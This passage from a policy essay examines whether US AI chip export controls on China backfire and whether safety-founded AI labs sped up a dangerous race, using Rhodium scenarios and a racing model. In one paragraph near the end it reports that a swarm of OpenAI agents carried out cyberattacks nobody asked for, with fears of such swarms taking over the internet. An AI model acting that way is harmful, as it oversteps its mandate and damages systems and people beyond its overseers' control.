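Albertson and colleagues cite four papers that conflict with the World Bank result, finding that blacklisting raised firms' innovation, research intensity or patenting. These papers strengthen the case that restrictions provoke a response, but not that the response cancels the gain from the restrictions. Patents measure inventions rather than usable products, and Liu and colleagues did not test whether firms ended up better equipped than they would have been if imports had continued. Evidence from the 2007 rule also may not apply to AI chips, because making them requires some of the world's most complex factory equipment, much of which the current controls withhold.

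### Would China have built the industry anyway?

China's government decided to build a leading chip industry eight years before the October 2022 AI controls, although the 2007 rule was already in force. In June 2014 its cabinet, the State Council, published guidelines that aimed to bring the main parts of the industry up to advanced international standards by 2030. A national chip investment fund followed that September.

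Tarun Chhabra, who worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, argues that such plans follow a pattern in which China buys a product until it can make its own, then pushes out the American seller. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, he sees almost no chance of stopping China from replacing American chips, and asks how close the AI race would be if China had been able to buy them freely in the meantime.

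The Chinese government's plan for a domestic chip industry did not guarantee it customers, because Chinese AI companies could still buy from Nvidia before the controls. The controls gave them a strong reason to try domestic chips, and so most likely sped up an effort already under way. How much they sped it up is unknown, because none of the firm-level studies isolates AI chips.

Beijing has also discouraged its companies from buying American chips. The Institute for Progress (IFP) gives two possible reasons. Beijing may want to secure customers for Chinese chip designers, in which case Washington might try to undercut those designers by selling better chips, such as Nvidia's B30A. Or Beijing may be holding out for the B30A in negotiations.

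Both readings weaken Huang's argument. If Beijing is protecting its own designers, it can give them customers whatever Washington does, and looser controls may not restore China's dependence. If it is bargaining for better chips, the controls are keeping it from something it badly wants. But Beijing may distrust American suppliers because Washington has cut off supplies before, so its discouragement of American chips does not clearly show what would have happened without the controls.

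### Doing more with fewer chips

The controls could also become less effective if China needed fewer chips. The usual example is DeepSeek, a Chinese lab that released its V3 model in December 2024 and then built R1 from it, a model comparable to OpenAI's o1. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* describes the resulting argument that huge numbers of advanced chips no longer seemed necessary to compete, because DeepSeek had done this with a fraction of the computing power.

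DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 export rules and the US government later restricted. Its success showed that a skilled team could do a lot with limited American hardware, not that Chinese factories had replaced that hardware.

Efficiency alone does not close the compute gap. Suppose one country has six times as much computing power as the other, and a new method doubles what each chip can do. If both use the method, the first country still has six times as much. DeepSeek published much of its method, so American labs could use it too. Efficiency helps the side with fewer chips catch up only if that side keeps its methods private, or if extra computing power stops making much difference.

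Chinese AI executives have described limited access to chips as a serious constraint. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, as saying in July 2024 that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Liang has also said, according to CSIS, that the restrictions force Chinese companies to use two to four times the computing power to get the same results. In May 2025, after DeepSeek's breakthrough, Wang Qi of Tencent's cloud business still called limited chips and computing resources the most severe problem. These statements are good evidence that the controls have restricted China's computing power, though executives may have reasons to blame Washington for their difficulties.

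China's top models lag behind the best American ones by several months or more, according to Brookings, a think tank. The American models lead on tests of mathematics, reasoning, coding and long tasks for AI agents. The lag could grow to nine months, according to *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026). Brookings points out that Chinese labs are also short of capital, so the export controls don't explain the whole lag.

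A lead of several months is much shorter than the two years in Amodei's example, and a lab that devoted six months to safety could lose it. The controls have probably not yet given labs the margin for caution he wanted, although the lead might have been smaller without them. Anthropic blames smuggling and other evasion for this, as well as distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. It says acting against both could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

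### What stricter controls could gain by 2030

Rhodium Group estimated the compute gap under two policies. If Washington policed smuggling and remote access and withdrew the H200 licences, the gap in 2027 would be 12x instead of 6x. Under a looser policy that let Chinese firms rent American computing power through large US cloud companies, the gap would peak at 7x in 2027. The gap in 2030 would depend on how fast China's own chip production grew.

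| Policy | 2030 gap if Chinese production grows slowly | 2030 gap if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|
| Strict enforcement | 17x | 5x |
| Looser policy | 5x | 3x |

More Chinese chips mean a smaller ratio of American to Chinese computing power, so under the looser policy 5x must belong to slow growth and 3x to fast growth. Inverting the ratios supports this. Under strict enforcement, China would have 6 percent of America's computing power with slow growth and 20 percent with fast growth. Under the looser policy, it would have 20 percent with slow growth and 33 percent with fast growth. Fast growth adds 13 or 14 percentage points under either policy, and looser access to American chips adds 13 or 14 at either growth rate.

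In each column, strict enforcement leaves the United States further ahead. To show that it backfires, a critic has to argue that it moves China from the slow column to the fast one. In the most extreme version of that argument, China's growth is fast only because of strict enforcement, so the right comparison is between strict enforcement with fast growth and the looser policy with slow growth. The gap is 5x in both cases, so the side effect would cancel the gain from strict enforcement but not reverse it.

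That extreme is unlikely, given China's 2014 plan and Beijing's own pressure on Chinese companies. Suppose instead that strict enforcement raised the chance of fast growth from 30 to 60 percent. On average, China would then have about 14 percent as much computing power as America in 2030, compared with 24 percent under the looser policy. These probabilities are invented, but the example shows that controls can be worth having even if they provoke a considerable response.

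Rhodium's figures are scenarios, and its two growth rates don't cover the full range of possible outcomes. Under both policies, Rhodium also assumes that Washington closes the routes for smuggling and unregulated rental, so the figures don't show what would have happened without any controls since 2022. Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is a muddled course between the two policies.

The scenarios also end in 2030. A Chinese industry that had caught up by then might keep growing, and Washington would have less left to withhold from it. As in the numerical model of a failing fix, a result that looks even could soon become a net loss. How much this matters depends on when a lead in computing power is most valuable. Supporters of strict controls expect AI systems to start building their own successors soon, which might give the front-runner a decisive advantage. In that case, the gap in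 2027 matters more than the gap in the 2030s. If AI's effects build up gradually, as Huang expects, a stronger Chinese chip industry after 2030 would be a much greater drawback of gaining a few years' lead.

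## AI companies founded for safety and the race between them

Several of the leading AI companies began with a promise to build the technology more safely than someone else would. Critics say these labs have made AI more dangerous than it would have been without them, because each one added a competitor to the race.

### Why the founders started them

The pattern goes back to DeepMind, the London company that Google bought in 2014. The writer Sebastian Mallaby told Mounk in *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence* that its scientific founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, met at a lecture on safety.

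OpenAI was a response to Google. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that almost certainly nothing could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In another email, from February 2016, Musk wrote that a DeepMind victory would be "really bad news" because he thought the company wanted one mind to rule the world.

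OpenAI (2015) described itself in its founding statement as a non-profit that would work for humanity as a whole and encourage its researchers to publish. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the statement on the day of the launch, including the hope that AI would be spread as widely "as is possible safely". The same sentence on OpenAI's website now omits "safely".

Dario Amodei and other OpenAI staff left to found Anthropic in 2021. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei explains that they hoped to make AI across the whole industry less dangerous than it would have been without Anthropic. This goal is unusually clear, and critics can fairly judge him by it.

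Musk launched xAI in 2023. That July, *Elon Musk and his archrival Sam Altman are racing* (Hagy, 2023) described both men as trying to build a superintelligent AI to save humanity from extinction. In June 2024 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which planned to make safe superintelligence its only product and to shield the work from short-term commercial pressure.

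Each founder saw an existing lab as part of the problem and responded by starting another, which looks like the repeated use of the same fix that Senge describes. But different people made each decision, and Sutskever changed the fix by trying to keep commercial pressure out. Repetition is also only a warning sign, so critics still have to show that the new labs did harm.

### The critics' argument

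The argument has four steps.

1. A new lab needs top researchers and a great deal of money, so it draws more of both into AI.
2. Rivals release their own models sooner for fear of falling behind.
3. The competition makes every lab less cautious, including the new one.
4. The resulting danger outweighs whatever the new lab does for safety.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote that OpenAI's launch "trashed humanity's chances of survival". According to Windows Central's *Experts are warning of AI's existential risks*, he has since said that some Anthropic employees are noticeably better than the rest of the industry, but that this makes no difference.

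Musk, who is far from Yudkowsky's circle, now says something similar about OpenAI, which he helped create. He told *The Economist* that backing OpenAI had ended up accelerating the race, as had Anthropic's later split from it, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026). Mallaby sees the same pattern of labs each promising to be safer than the last, but thinks it too fatalistic to conclude that nobody can control the technology.

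The founders' emails support the first step. Musk wanted OpenAI to announce much more than $100 million so that it wouldn't sound hopeless next to Google and Facebook, and the launch statement promised $1 billion. On launch day, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make huge counteroffers to the whole team. The next day, OpenAI raised everyone's salary by $100,000. Higher pay doesn't prove that more people worked on AI, though, since many of these researchers would have done the same work at Google.

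The best evidence for the second step concerns ChatGPT. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *The Atlantic* in November 2023 that OpenAI's leaders decided to release it after hearing that Anthropic was developing a chatbot. Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and, according to its *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), had used it for safety research instead of releasing it. If *The Atlantic*'s account is right, Anthropic sped up the race while trying not to, because OpenAI acted on a rumour about its chatbot.

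Google's managers reacted within weeks by declaring a "code red". The company announced the chatbot Bard in February 2023 and merged its two main AI labs that April. Google already had a similar chatbot, LaMDA, which it had been slow to release, so the technology was coming anyway, but competition led Google to release it sooner.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), published two years before OpenAI's launch, models how competition could lead AI teams to take fewer precautions. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The probability that the winner's AI works is equal to the winner's safety level, and if the AI doesn't work, there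 is a disaster.

Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. When a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In a two-team example, μ and e both equal 1 and neither team knows anyone's capability, even its own. If both choose a safety level of 0.9, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.45. If one team cuts its safety to 0.8, it wins 59.5 percent of the time and its expected payoff rises to 0.476. Its rival has the same incentive, so the cuts continue until both reach 0.5, where a further cut to 0.4 would lower a team's expected payoff from 0.25 to 0.238. Both teams are then worse off than when they started, and the risk of disaster is 50 percent.

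With n teams, each team settles on a safety level of μ ÷ (e × n), capped at 1. The table shows the risk of disaster when enmity is 1.

| Teams | μ = 0.5 | μ = 1 | μ = 2 | μ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 83% | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| 5 | 90% | 80% | 60% | 0% |

When μ is low, risk-taking counts for more than skill, and the race is dangerous however many teams there are. A third team raises the risk by only 8 percentage points at a μ of 0.5, because the risk is already high, but by 33 points at a μ of 2. When skill counts for much more than risk-taking, a few extra teams don't raise the risk.

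Extra teams can even reduce the risk if each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. With a μ of 5 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 3 percent for two teams and 1.3 percent for five. The risk falls because only weak teams take risks in this version, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

The formula multiplies the number of teams by their enmity, so a third team would leave the risk unchanged if its arrival also reduced enmity by a third. There is little sign that the real labs have reduced enmity. Musk says Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they had lost trust in Altman. He sought $150 billion in damages from OpenAI, Altman and others, but a jury found that he had sued too late.

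The model leaves out a team that values safety for its own sake. Suppose two ordinary teams face a third that always takes complete precautions, with μ and e again equal to 1. By the same reasoning, the ordinary teams settle on a safety level of about 0.48, and the risk is 50 percent, almost the same as without the third team. The careful team does little harm, but it wins less than 4 percent of the time, too rarely to reduce the risk much. To do that, it would have to be more capable than its rivals or get them to behave differently.

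The model also leaves out timing. In it, extra teams affect how careful the winner is but not when it wins, so it can't be used to test the claim that safety-motivated labs made powerful AI arrive sooner.

### The case for the labs

OpenAI's defenders share Altman's premise that someone would have built the technology anyway. Google had the money, the researchers and a chatbot. A participant in *How to think about and deal with OpenAI*, an online debate about Yudkowsky's charge, adds that OpenAI may even have given the world more time, because it had far fewer resources than DeepMind. If DeepMind had been the first to build a model like GPT-3, it could have scaled it up faster, leaving less time between the first sign of what such models could become and the finished product.

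In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argues that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. If he is right, the time lost to competition before then mattered less than the time being lost now. It still mattered somewhat, since lawmakers and safety researchers could have used it to prepare.

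The second defence is that a careful lab changes its rivals' behaviour, as it must under the model. Amodei calls this the "race to the top". He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few recruits do so. He presents no data, but the mechanism is plausible because AI companies compete hard for a small number of researchers.

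Third, a frontier lab can do things that outsiders cannot. Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Until then, only a small group of cyber defence partners could use them. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei thinks this probably used up much of a lead of several months. By October, Anthropic was saying that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security flaws. The delay gave defenders a head start of some months, which an outside research group could not have given them.

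Frontier labs also influence the law. Amodei cites Anthropic's role in SB 53, a California safety law. *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023) credits OpenAI's testimony to Congress with helping people face the risk of extinction more than they would have if OpenAI did not exist. But companies can use the same influence to weaken laws, and Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* accuses Anthropic of having watered down bills.

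### Who copied whom

Published safety frameworks are the best test of the race to the top, because their dates show the order in which companies published them. They set out which dangerous abilities a company will test for and what safeguards it will then require. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. TIME's *Dario Amodei* describes the other two as following Anthropic's lead.

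The order fits that account but doesn't prove it. *Two Anthropics* notes that large labs under similar pressure from regulators may have arrived at similar documents independently. Governments were asking for such documents, and Google DeepMind published its framework days before a summit in Seoul where 16 companies promised to produce one. *Two Anthropics* also argues that rivals have less reason to copy a company once it competes with them for revenue and contracts, whereas Amodei thinks the race to the top works better when the company setting the example is one of the leaders in the field.

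Later revisions to the companies' safety policies support the critics. In April 2025 OpenAI said that it might adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to halt development if its models outpaced its safety procedures. It argued that if a careful company paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", as Shapero (2026) reports in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*.

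Anthropic's own statement is close to the third step of the critics' argument. Earlier versions of the policy had allowed for revision if other companies did not make similar commitments, so the change was not a complete surprise. Dropping a promise makes the world more dangerous than if nobody had made it only if the promise had effects of its own. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* therefore raises the question of how far Anthropic benefited from people who had acted on its earlier commitments. Amodei says many recruits joined because of the company's responsible practices. If the halting commitment was one of their reasons, it helped build Anthropic into a frontier lab before the company dropped it.

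### Leading the race and asking for limits

Anthropic has grown from a small lab trying to influence larger ones into a leading AI company. *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports that Musk said in July 2026 that no company had released a model as good as Anthropic's best. Anthropic filed to go public on October 26. Fortune reported that a trust elects most of its board, that the trustees may not directly hold its stock, and that public shareholders will have almost no control. This arrangement may protect Anthropic from impatient investors, but it will still face pressure from competitors.

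Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". In September 2026 he called for companies to slow how quickly they make models more capable, because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet.

He proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Second, democratic countries and their AI companies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, governments would seek agreement with China while keeping export controls. Anthropic took the first step on its own. In November he added principles for legislation, including speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement.

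In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when it made its proposal. A slowdown could protect its lead. When Amodei asked for mandatory testing in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Anthropic would be accused of trying to protect its lead.

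Even so, Altman and Musk responded favourably, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, recommended steps similar to outside evaluation across the industry. This is some evidence for the race to the top, since rival chief executives would probably have given the same proposal less attention if it had come from an outsider. The proposal also implies that good examples are not enough by themselves.

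### A fix that fails, or escalation?

The counterfactual is harder to establish here than in the other two cases. Researchers can train copies of a model with opposite rewards, and economists can compare firms that a trade rule affected with firms it didn't affect, but nobody can rerun the past decade without OpenAI. There are also too few frontier labs for a statistical comparison, and each has influenced all the others. The available evidence, such as the salary emails and the reporting on ChatGPT, can show that a lab changed a rival's decision but not how much it changed the total risk.

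The verdict also depends on which problem the founders meant to solve. Slashdot's *Musk Testifies OpenAI Was Created As Nonprofit To Counter Google* reports that Musk testified he wanted a counterweight to Google. By that standard OpenAI succeeded, because Google no longer dominates AI, and the faster race harms a different goal. If the founders meant to prevent careless development, the race does worsen the problem they set out to solve. But an early gain is hard to find in that case, because OpenAI's launch did not make Google visibly more careful. Anthropic has a better claim to an early gain, since its framework came first and rivals published similar ones, but it is unclear how much Anthropic influenced them.

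The history better fits a pattern of escalation, in which each side's attempt to make itself safer provokes the other. Escalation doesn't require things to improve at first, and it explains why Google responded to ChatGPT, why OpenAI responded to a rumour about Anthropic, and why Anthropic would no longer promise to stop alone. It doesn't show that the founders made things worse overall, because Google might have ended up in a similar race with Meta or a Chinese company.

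It does suggest a different remedy. In an escalation, one more careful competitor is unlikely to help much, and the rivals need an agreement instead. Armstrong and colleagues likewise recommended building trust, merging teams and agreeing on common aims. Amodei's second step is an agreement of this kind, though he acknowledges that parts of it would be legally difficult without government support.
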